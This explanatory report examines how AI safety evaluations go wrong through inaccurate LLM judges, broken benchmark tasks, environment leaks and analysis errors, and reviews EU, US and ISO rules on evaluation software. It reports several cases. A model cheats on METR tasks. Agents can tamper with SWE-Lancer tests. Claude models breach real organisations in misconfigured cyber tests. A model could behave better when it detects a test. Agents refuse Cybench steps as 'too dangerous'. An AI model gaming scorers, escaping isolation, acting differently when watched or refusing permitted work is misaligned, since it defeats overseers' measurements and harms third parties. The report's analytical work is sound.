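observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving this for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. With a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.95 and an observed rate of 8%, the true rate of harmful answers is 0.03/0.85, or about 3.5%, which is about 35 of the 1,000 answers. The judge correctly flags 32 of them and wrongly flags 48 of the 965 harmless answers, so most of its flags are false alarms.

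Now suppose the judge's supplier updates it and its specificity falls to 0.93. The tester runs the same model again and the observed rate rises to about 9.9%, which makes the model look almost a quarter worse. If a developer had promised extra safeguards above 9%, the update alone would trigger them. Correcting the new result with the old specificity wrongly gives a true rate of 5.8%. The tester has to recalibrate the judge after every update, much as an engineer retests a simulation code after a change to the operating system.

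Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show which way an uncorrected rate is wrong. It is too high if the true rate is below

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

and too low if the true rate is above it. For the original judge, the dividing line is 0.05/0.15, or one third. Well-behaved models usually fall far below that, so this judge makes them look more dangerous than they are. That may seem like a cautious kind of error, but it also hides differences between models. A model with a true rate of 1% would have an observed rate of 5.9%, not very different from 8%, although the other model gives harmful answers 3.5 times as often.

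The correction also adds uncertainty, because the tester knows the judge's error rates only approximately. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers in the calibration set, the method used by Lee and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval from zero to roughly 8% for the true rate of 3.5%. Testing the model on more questions would not narrow this interval. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so the tester should mainly add harmless answers to the calibration set. Estimating the true rate to within one percentage point would take about 2,400 of them. Lee and colleagues recommend marking a small pilot set first and using it to decide how many answers of each kind to add.

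*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies two further limits. If the judge is weak, the denominator of the formula is close to zero and the corrected rate becomes unstable. A tester who uses one calibration for several models also assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often on all of them, and a new model with an unusual answering style could easily make this assumption false.

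### How accurate the judges are on safety tests

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four judges with the majority verdict of human markers on 596 answers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. One judge was a classifier built for judging jailbreaks, and the other three were general language models given instructions.

| Judge | Harmful answers it caught | Share of its flags that were correct | Overall accuracy |
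|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 57% |

These figures imply that about 270 of the 596 answers were harmful. The last judge caught only about 16 of them. Its 57% accuracy is barely better than the 55% it would have scored by labelling every answer harmless. For this judge, the denominator of the correction is about 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of about 19 points in the corrected rate. The three language models are small, and larger ones may do much better. But a developer who tested a dangerous model with one of these three would probably conclude that it was fairly safe.

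Other judges err in the opposite direction. *SARSteer* (2025), which describes a method for making audio models refuse harmful requests, compares an LLM judge with human markers on 500 answers.

| | Judge says harmless | Judge says harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Humans say harmless | 271 | 43 |
| Humans say harmful | 3 | 183 |

The judge's sensitivity is 98% and its specificity is 86%. In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused the request and then explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative. The judge flagged these answers because of their topic, so a developer could make a model look more dangerous by training it to explain its refusals. In this sample, 37% of the answers were harmful. If the same judge marked a model that gave harmful answers only 2% of the time, it would flag about 15% of the answers, and almost nine in ten of those flags would be wrong.

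The percentage of answers on which a judge and a human agree can also mislead, because some agreement happens by chance. If each labels 85% of answers harmful at random, they will still agree on about 75% of all answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is at the level of chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. *MHSafeEval* (2026), on the safety of AI counsellors, reports that a judge agreed with human markers on 78% to 87% of about 90 answers, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39, which counts as "fair" on a common scale.

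A judge's accuracy also depends on the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges were generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. Different judges also gave contrasting verdicts on the same answer. Calibrating a judge on violent content therefore gives little evidence of how well it will mark financial advice, just as tests on large pipe breaks do not validate a code for small ones.

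### Faults in tasks and tests

The best-documented faults are in tests of programming ability. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each from a real issue in an open-source project. The model changes the project's code, and solves the problem if the changed code passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 to replace an earlier one that had many faulty problems, after three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

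By early 2026 the best score had risen by only six points in six months, to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were really the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its audit of 138 problems that o3, one of its models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and a further team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

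- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the task did not require. In one case they looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution under another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions that the description did not mention.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, just above the record. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI then found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some problems, so the models must have seen those problems in training. The faulty tests lowered the scores and the leaked solutions raised them, so the net error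 is unknown. Some tests are also too lenient. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which project maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests.

After 18 months, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too, and described the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). The engineers reported lenient tests more than twice as often as the agents did.

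OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that had passed the filter. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

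Both benchmarks measure general programming ability, but OpenAI uses such results in safety decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards its models need. OpenAI acknowledges that a flawed evaluation can misrepresent the case for a model's safety, but it has not identified any decision that the faulty tasks changed. Tests that reject correct work are the more worrying fault for safety, because they make a model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is.

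Problems written specially for a benchmark can also be faulty. FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In June 2026 the institute published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The hardest tier had by then been in use for about eleven months. FrontierMath tests mathematical ability, so a wrong answer key has no obvious effect on a safety decision.

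#### Ten benchmarks for agents

Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular benchmarks for agents and ran experiments to measure the faults they found. The tasks in seven benchmarks did not properly test the intended skill, the scorers in seven did not reliably detect success, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The table shows some of these faults and one from CVE-Bench, a benchmark the team corrected separately.

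| Benchmark | What it tests | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Customer service | Doing nothing counts as success on tasks that are meant to be impossible | An agent that does nothing gets 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Paid programming work | Agents can interfere with the tests | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Programs for graphics chips | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape of the data | About 31 points too high |
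| OSWorld, browser tasks | Using a computer | Websites changed after the release | 28 points too low for one agent |
| CVE-Bench | Attacking vulnerable websites | The scorer looks for a sign of one type of attack, whether or not the attack worked | About 33 points too high |

The do-nothing agent scored higher on τ-bench than an agent that used GPT-4o, a capable model at the time. A tester can run a do-nothing agent in a few minutes, and doing so would have exposed this fault before anyone published a score.

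Only CVE-Bench in this table directly measures a dangerous capability. Its second fault was in the environment, where agents could reach a server by a shortcut and get credit for an attack they had not carried out. The researchers suspected this when agents passed that check every time in trial runs. Success rates fell by 10% after the researchers closed the shortcut. They made both corrections during the benchmark's development, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement. Without the corrections, the scores would have made models look more dangerous than they were, and a developer might have added unnecessary safeguards or learned to ignore the test.

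### Faults in the environment

Testers do not control everything in the environment. OSWorld relied on live websites, and changes to their layout, addresses and functions broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the whole environment when a benchmark comes out, which amounts to configuration control.

The test environment can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. AgentHarm is a safety test that measures whether agents carry out harmful requests. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions that AgentHarm's error messages included a file path with the word "benchmark", which researchers noticed only later. A model that recognised the test could have behaved better than it would in real use, and its score would then have made it look safer than it was.

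The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, found several faults in Harbor, the harness it used to run SWE-bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the faults appeared in CAIS's first large runs and that CAIS contributed the repairs to the project. CAIS checked its setup by reproducing the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, much as a user might run a code developer's sample problems after installation. This check was sensible but could not have revealed the broken tasks, because both organisations used the same ones.

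In the most serious environment fault on record, three of Anthropic's Claude models broke into three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. One model released harmful software that ran on 15 systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations were misconfigured and dated back to April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July 2026, up to four months later.

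A harness for cybersecurity tests runs the model's commands on real computers, and only the isolation of the test environment keeps an attack from reaching other people's computers. This part of the evaluation software is therefore more like the equipment that starts a reactor's pumps than like the code that calculates cladding temperatures, because a fault in it can cause damage directly. A tester could check every score and still miss a fault in the isolation, which could matter more than any scoring error.

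### Faults in the analysis

The program that combines the marks can be wrong even if every mark is right. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a mistake it had recently fixed in its time horizons, involving regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following a few data points too closely. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A model's horizon could therefore fall from 10 hours to 8 with no change in its marks.

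Recent models are probably more sensitive to such choices because they solve most of the short tasks, so a few long tasks determine where the curve passes 50%. In a progress report, METR (2026) called even its enlarged suite "nearly saturated". Still, 20% is small compared with the statistical uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, the upper end of METR's confidence interval in January was 2.3 times the estimate. A decision that depended on the difference between 8 and 10 hours would have been poor even before the correction.

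Three months later, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model, with access to the model's unedited reasoning. METR (2026) reports that the model's detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model it had tested with the same kind of agent software. Cheating here roughly means getting a task marked as solved without doing it in the intended way. No correction to the formula could solve the problem this created. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs with cheating, as these figures from R&D World show.

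| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

The first rule may underestimate a model that cheats, because the model may also be able to do the task honestly. The last rule gives it credit for work it did not do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving out the cheating runs meant discarding data from some of the most informative tasks. METR rightly did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, so nobody should have based a safety decision on one of them.

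Under METR's usual rule, a model that cheats more often scores lower. This is a particular problem in safety work, because skill at finding weaknesses in a scorer could itself be dangerous. Testers should therefore report the cheating rate next to the score, as METR did.

METR disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. METR therefore lacked full managerial independence as IEEE 1012 defines it, even though it published an inconvenient result.

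### Reading the transcripts

A harness can record every message, command and error in a run. People who read these transcripts often find faults that the scores do not show. Kirgis and colleagues collected several such cases. In one, a scoring fault in METR's HCAST tasks led to a 16% underestimate for the model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They also studied the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, using runs by 13 agents. They began with tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks on which better agents failed more often, since both patterns suggest that the task is at fault. LLM judges then read the full transcripts and the stored answers, without seeing the marks, and decided whether each run deserved a pass. Finally, people checked each task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50. The stored answer contradicted the airline's policy in nine tasks, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database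 or the scoring had errors in eight.

Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 score from 20.8% to 40.0%. The agents had almost never solved them reliably, so excluding them halved the number of tasks but barely changed the average number solved, which went from 10.4 of 50 to 10 of 25. The higher score is therefore a better measure only if the excluded tasks were faulty rather than merely difficult. The manual check is good evidence that they were faulty, and another team had separately found many of the same problems.

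The transcripts also showed that simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two agents had about the same pass^5 score.

Dubois and colleagues, who include staff of the British and American government testing bodies, give an example that matters more for safety. They ran Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, ten times and got unexpectedly low scores. In some transcripts, the agent refused key steps, often with the explanation that they were "too dangerous", or stopped halfway. The scorer counted these refusals as failures. A tester who looked only at the score would have concluded that the model lacked the skill, though it might have shown the skill if someone had got around its refusals. A search for words such as "sorry" found only a few of these cases, because models refuse in many different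 ways.

Nobody can read every transcript of a large evaluation. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some from each score category, along with runs that barely passed, ended in an error or succeeded suspiciously quickly. A random sample is also useful because it can reveal faults that nobody suspected. If a scoring fault caused 5% of the failures, a tester who read 60 randomly chosen failed runs would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, though they would still have to recognise it.

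Kirgis and colleagues consider the objections that long transcripts require LLM judges, which make mistakes and need checking themselves, and that the money spent on reading transcripts might be better spent on more tasks. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing the task, and that a few close readings reveal more than additional runs do. The second reply is convincing for faults like those in τ-bench, since more runs scored against a wrong stored answer would only have produced more wrong marks. The first is less certain, given how much safety judges vary in accuracy. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking the judge's labels against human ones, preferably on transcripts that were not used to write the judge's instructions.

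Outsiders can do this work only if they have the transcripts. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft American guidance on AI benchmarks, argues for releasing them. It also gives another reason to look for scoring faults: an agent that is confident and right will look overconfident if the stored answer is wrong. When the researchers removed faulty τ-bench tasks, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success. But published transcripts can leak solutions into the training data of later models, as happened with the public code behind SWE-bench. Kirgis and colleagues therefore propose removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access.

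## What present rules ask of AI evaluation software

Most rules on AI safety evaluations cover the evaluation as a whole and hardly mention the harness or the scorer. The binding laws are short and general. The details are in a code of practice that AI developers can choose to sign and in non-binding guidance.

### What the law requires

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models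 released before August 2025.

The Act does not explain how a developer should show that a tool works. A harness that many companies use might count as standardised even if its scorer rejects correct answers. Developers must describe their evaluation methods, criteria and results in their technical documentation, but they don't have to hire anyone from outside to check them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their own assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that.

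### The European Code of Practice

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the Code to help companies comply with the AI Act, and the Commission confirmed that it was adequate for this purpose. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed all of it. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers evaluations. Meta is not on the list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

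*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) makes clear that signing is not conclusive proof of compliance either. Signing mainly helps by letting the Commission check a signatory against a known set of commitments. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs who led the drafting wrote that they expected these commitments to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They also wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. The Commission needs people who can read the evaluations, and the NRC's experience with Maine Yankee shows that a regulator can impose conditions and then fail to check whether they are met.

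#### Valid and reproducible results

Appendix 3 of the chapter commits signatories to conducting model evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary divides into three qualities.

| Quality | Meaning | Examples of how to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The results are as accurate as science allows in the test setting, with no flaws of method that could undermine them | Large enough samples, repeated runs under varied conditions, close reading of transcripts, keeping test data out of training |
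| External validity | The evaluation is calibrated well enough for its results to stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test | A record of the test environment, how it differs from real use and how varied it is |
| Reproducibility | The same data, code, techniques and conditions give consistent results, so that others can check or improve on them | Repetition by independent third parties, release of code and data to the AI Office, use of public tools |

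Of these, internal validity comes closest to requiring correct software. A scorer that rejects "4 m" because the stored answer is "4 metres" makes the result less accurate, so a signatory that knows about the fault should repair it. The glossary's examples, especially close reading of transcripts, would help find many such faults. But they are only examples, and they do not include running the scorer on answers whose correct marks are known.

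Checking external validity resembles validating a simulation code. But testers often cannot safely measure a dangerous capability in the real world, so a signatory may have to describe how the test differs from reality instead. That description is useful, but it does not give the size of the resulting error.

Reproducibility is easier to demonstrate but proves less, because the faulty scorer will reject "4 m" every time, in every laboratory that installs it. Still, this requirement probably improves the software most, because nobody can repeat an evaluation unless its developers kept the code and settings.

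#### Two ways around Appendix 3

The full standard applies to the risk assessment that a company must complete before releasing a model. During development, signatories also run "lighter-touch" evaluations at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. These evaluations can be automated and do not have to meet Appendix 3.

This is a graded approach, and it is reasonable not to require a month of work for every routine test. But signatories also use the results to decide whether to look more closely. If a weak scorer makes a score too low, the model might get no further scrutiny until the full assessment, and the company's own staff could be using it in the meantime.

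The other exemption concerns models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. Suppose the earlier model solved 50% of the tasks in a benchmark. The new model solves 60%, but it writes its answers in a new format, and the scorer wrongly rejects a sixth of the correct ones. Its score is therefore also 50%, and it appears no more capable than the earlier model.

To qualify, the new model must score low, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm, know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk, and allow a wide enough margin for measurement errors. But a company that doesn't know about the fault in the scorer could easily make the margin too small. If the model qualifies, the company no longer needs an independent external evaluation, which is one of the checks most likely to reveal the fault.

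#### The people who run the evaluations

An evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. Samwald and colleagues list three "indicative" qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- having designed an evaluation method for that risk that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used
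- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

The team also needs enough time, computing power and access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The company must pay for engineers who can find and fix software bugs and model refusals that might make the model look less capable than it is. This is the most direct reference to faulty software in Appendix 3. Faults that raise a score are covered only by the general requirement of internal validity, whereas the NRC counts errors in cooling calculations whether they raise or lower the result.

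Companies objected to detailed requirements for staff while the Code was still a draft. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, sent to the German economy ministry in April 2025, argues that credentials such as a PhD favour one type of assessor without evidence that they matter. It adds that in large companies, researchers may design an evaluation while security engineers run it. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbying, attributes the submission to Microsoft's German subsidiary. Microsoft wanted the criteria to remain optional until there were verifiable standards. The Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a technology industry blog post, also complained of "highly prescriptive measures" on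 setting up evaluation teams.

The final text still mentions the PhD, but engineering experience can replace it, and the whole list is only indicative. Microsoft was right that a degree is weak evidence that someone can run an evaluation correctly or find a fault in one. A virologist with a doctorate may be excellent at judging whether an answer is dangerous and never notice that the harness cuts off long answers. But three years in a relevant field do not show that skill either. Nothing in the list requires a person to demonstrate it, so the objection loosened the credentials without producing a better test of competence.

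#### Independent external evaluators

Outside evaluation was controversial from the start. The Decoder reported that the Code's first draft called for tests by the AI Office and third parties, which the Act itself did not provide for. Microsoft argued that outside assessment should be optional because the science was new, qualified assessors were few, and the Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing. The final Code keeps the requirement, with exceptions.

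An "independent external" evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies must protect this freedom. The evaluator must also know the field, have experience with model evaluations, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets.

This definition covers much of what IEEE 1012 calls managerial and financial independence, but it doesn't specify how much of an evaluator's income can come from one developer before the evaluator counts as dependent on it. A share of 5% is probably too small to create dependence, and 80% is probably enough. The definition also protects the evaluator's conclusions but doesn't expressly mention their publication, which OpenAI's staff had to approve in METR's case.

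The definition doesn't require technical independence. An outside team could run the developer's harness and LLM judge, with any faults they contain, and still count as independent.

A company can go without an external evaluator if it searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days is one acceptable way to search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code does not set the size of this allowance.

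More outsiders can test a model after its release. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless an equally safe model is already available. Signatories also must not retaliate against evaluators who test and publish in good faith. These outside tests could reveal errors in the company's own results, but only once people are already using the model.

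#### Records and incidents

Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including methods and results, for at least ten years after a model's release and give it to the AI Office on request. This record would help trace the effects of a scoring fault found years later if it identified the scorer's version, but the Code does not expressly require version numbers in this record.

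The duty to report incidents covers harm involving a model. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must report the breach within five days of learning that the model was involved. Such a breach could presumably include a model escaping from a badly isolated harness and attacking other people's computers. The Code also calls for isolating models, for example in virtual machines, to reduce the risk that they copy themselves elsewhere.

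Under present rules, a fault that only changes a score does not count as an incident. A company must repeat its risk assessment if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, and a badly wrong score could undermine those reasons. But the rules have no equivalent of the NRC's 50 °F threshold, above which an error must be reported quickly whether or not it changes the conclusion.

### Guidance from the International Network

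The most practical advice on the software itself comes from *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, announced the document on 24 July. The network's advice is voluntary and intended for third-party evaluators who run existing tests.

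#### Code, versions and logs

The Network recommends three practices for writing evaluation code.

**Versioning.** Every version of an evaluation should have a number such as 1.0.0. The first digit changes after a significant design change, the second after a smaller addition or adjustment, and the third after a bug fix. Anyone can then trace a score to the version that produced it.

This versioning scheme can mislead people who compare scores. METR's 2026 correction to its time horizons was a bug fix, so it would have changed only the last digit of the version number, and a reader might have assumed that versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.1 were interchangeable. Evaluators should therefore also report how much each fix changes earlier scores.

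Evaluation code should be modular, with separate and interchangeable parts. If the scorer is a separate module, an evaluator who finds a fault in it can replace it and rescore the stored answers without paying to run the model again.

The evaluator should document what the evaluation measures, how it is structured and its known limitations. This is much less than DOE wanted for its toolbox codes. A reviewer could learn what the scorer is supposed to do but might not find out whether anyone had tested it.

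The evaluation logs should contain everything the model received and produced, along with the judge's transcript. The evaluator should also record the model's version, its provider, the settings and the commit hash, a code that identifies an exact saved state of the program. The hash changes whenever an edit to the program is saved, even if someone forgets to update the version number. Each log should also show whether it comes from a debugging run or the final test, so that nobody picks the best of several trial runs by mistake.

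The Network advises evaluators to start with a few tasks, check that the logs and scores look right, and repair any faults before trying a larger batch, rather than launching the whole evaluation at once. It also advises them to read transcripts, particularly of failed or strange runs. If a scorer rejects every answer that ends with a full stop, ten answers may be enough to reveal the fault, but this check will probably miss a fault that affects one answer in 200.

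Errors can come from the model as well as the harness. A provider may run a cheaper version that stores the model's internal numbers less precisely, or accept only shorter inputs. The Network therefore recommends comparing a few early results with published scores and investigating large differences. Matching scores do not rule out a fault that also affected the published results.

#### Checking the judge

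The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers comparing automated marks with human marks one of the most important steps in moving away from human markers. The sample used for this comparison should represent the answers that the automated judge will mark. Evaluators can also use several judges, measure how often the judges agree, or apply a statistical method called prediction-powered inference.

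In its simplest form, this method uses human marks to measure the judge's average error and then subtracts it. Suppose the judge flags 8% of 1,000 answers as harmful. People mark another 200 answers from the same model and find 9 harmful (4.5%), while the judge flags 18 of them (9%). The judge's rate is 4.5 percentage points too high on this sample, so the estimate for the model is

8% − (9% − 4.5%) = 3.5%.

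If the judge caught eight of the nine harmful answers and raised ten false alarms, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 7%. Because people mark answers from the model under test, the evaluator does not have to assume that the judge makes the same mistakes on every model. However, people must mark a new set of answers for each model.

The Network gives no minimum sample size or accuracy. An evaluator could compare the judge with people on 20 answers, find that they agreed on 14, and report that it had checked the judge. The report should at least include both numbers, so that readers can decide whether the check was good enough.

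#### Keeping test questions apart

Evaluators often tune prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model. The Network warns that tuning on the same questions used for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

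This is the same precaution as reserving some experiments when fitting a simulation code, but it leaves fewer tasks for the final score. A benchmark with 40 tasks would leave about ten. If the model solved half of them, the 95% margin of error would be roughly ±30 percentage points, which is too large for most safety decisions. The Network points out that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more. For a small benchmark, the evaluator may do better to tune on a different set of tasks.

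#### What the guidance leaves out

The document covers automated tests of what a model can do, mostly with multiple-choice or open-ended questions. It excludes several kinds of evaluation that matter greatly for safety:

- agentic evaluations
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- tests of safeguards, including attempts to get around a model's refusals
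- studies of how much a model helps people to carry out a task

It also leaves out the design of new evaluations and the interpretation of results. The Network notes that many of its practices suit agentic evaluations, and refers evaluators to other publications, including Zhu and colleagues' checklist, for the additional problems. But the faulty airline tasks, the escape from a cybersecurity test and the inaccurate jailbreak judges all belong to the excluded kinds of evaluation. The document gives no specific instructions for keeping an agent inside its test environment.

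The Network gives little advice on ordinary scoring programs, even for the tests its guidance covers. It wants evaluators to check LLM judges against human judgments, but for a scorer that compares text or runs tests, it relies mainly on trial runs and reading transcripts. It doesn't suggest keeping a set of answers known to be right or wrong and running the scorer on them after every change. It also doesn't rank its recommendations for evaluators with little money, and it describes how to do so as an open question. A graded approach would help, since a comparison of two chatbots for a shop doesn't need the same controls as a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons.

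### The American drafts

The Network built largely on NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST announced the initial draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The Network's document still linked to that draft in July, so NIST had probably not issued a final version by then.

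The American draft has a broader scope. It covers AI agents as well as language models, and it has a section on analysing and reporting results, which the Network leaves out. Reporting matters because correct scores can still lead to a wrong conclusion, for example if the report gives an average without its uncertainty. NIST also hopes to help people who only read evaluation reports, such as buyers of AI systems.

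A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), followed in August, with comments due by 6 October. It describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals and helps organisations choose and combine tests. It is meant for many kinds of AI, from statistical models to agents. NIST asked commenters for better definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, so these basic terms are not settled.

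### A standard for testing laboratories

Laboratories that test drinking water or building materials have long worked under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration. The standard is voluntary unless a law or a customer requires it. A national accreditation body can assess a laboratory against it and confirm that the laboratory is competent to do particular tests.

The laboratory must define the education, training, skills and experience needed for each job that affects its results. It must also supervise staff, monitor their competence and authorise them for specific tasks, such as changing a test method or interpreting results. This is closer to the NRC's idea of a qualified user than the Code's list of credentials, because the laboratory authorises people for the work they actually do.

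The standard also covers software. Before using a system that collects, processes or reports data, the laboratory must validate that the system and the connections between its parts work. The laboratory must also authorise, document and validate later changes before they take effect, and check calculations and data transfers systematically. For an AI evaluator, such systems would naturally include the harness, the scorer and the program that combines the marks.

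A note in the standard allows laboratories to treat commercial off-the-shelf software as sufficiently validated if it is in general use and they use it within its designed range. That is sensible for a spreadsheet program. Even if an AI evaluator argued that the same applies to a popular harness, the harness's popularity would be little evidence that a newly written scorer running inside it works correctly.

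Accredited laboratories also compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can. In a typical exercise, each laboratory measures a sample of the same material without knowing the others' results. AI evaluators could do this by scoring the same set of stored model answers, which would separate differences between scorers from variation in the model's responses.

Accreditation covers only the tests within the laboratory's stated scope. Accreditation to check whether ordinary software meets its specification does not extend to measuring whether a model can plan a cyberattack. Anyone relying on an AI evaluator's accreditation should therefore check that the scope names the relevant kind of evaluation. The Code of Practice does not require external evaluators to be accredited.

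### The requirements side by side

An evaluation's equivalent of an input deck includes its tasks, stored answers, prompts, model version and settings. None of the texts in the table requires a second person to check all of these against their sources before the run, as a second engineer does for a reactor calculation.

| Source | Legal force | Training and competence | Documentation | Input checks | Independent review |
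|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 and related provisions | Binding in the EU, with fines | Nothing specific | Evaluation methods, criteria and results | Nothing specific beyond standardised protocols and tools | Not required; companies may test internally |
| California's 2025 act | Binding on large developers | Nothing specific | Published framework and summaries of risk assessments | Nothing specific | Companies disclose how they use third parties |
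| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with the AI Act | Technical and subject knowledge, with indicative credentials | Detailed description of evaluations, kept for at least ten years | Examples include keeping test data out of training and disclosing the test environment | External evaluators before release, with exceptions |
| The Network's guidance | Voluntary | No staff qualifications | Versions, settings, full logs and known limitations | Inspecting test questions where possible, and small trial runs | Supports outside review but does not require it |
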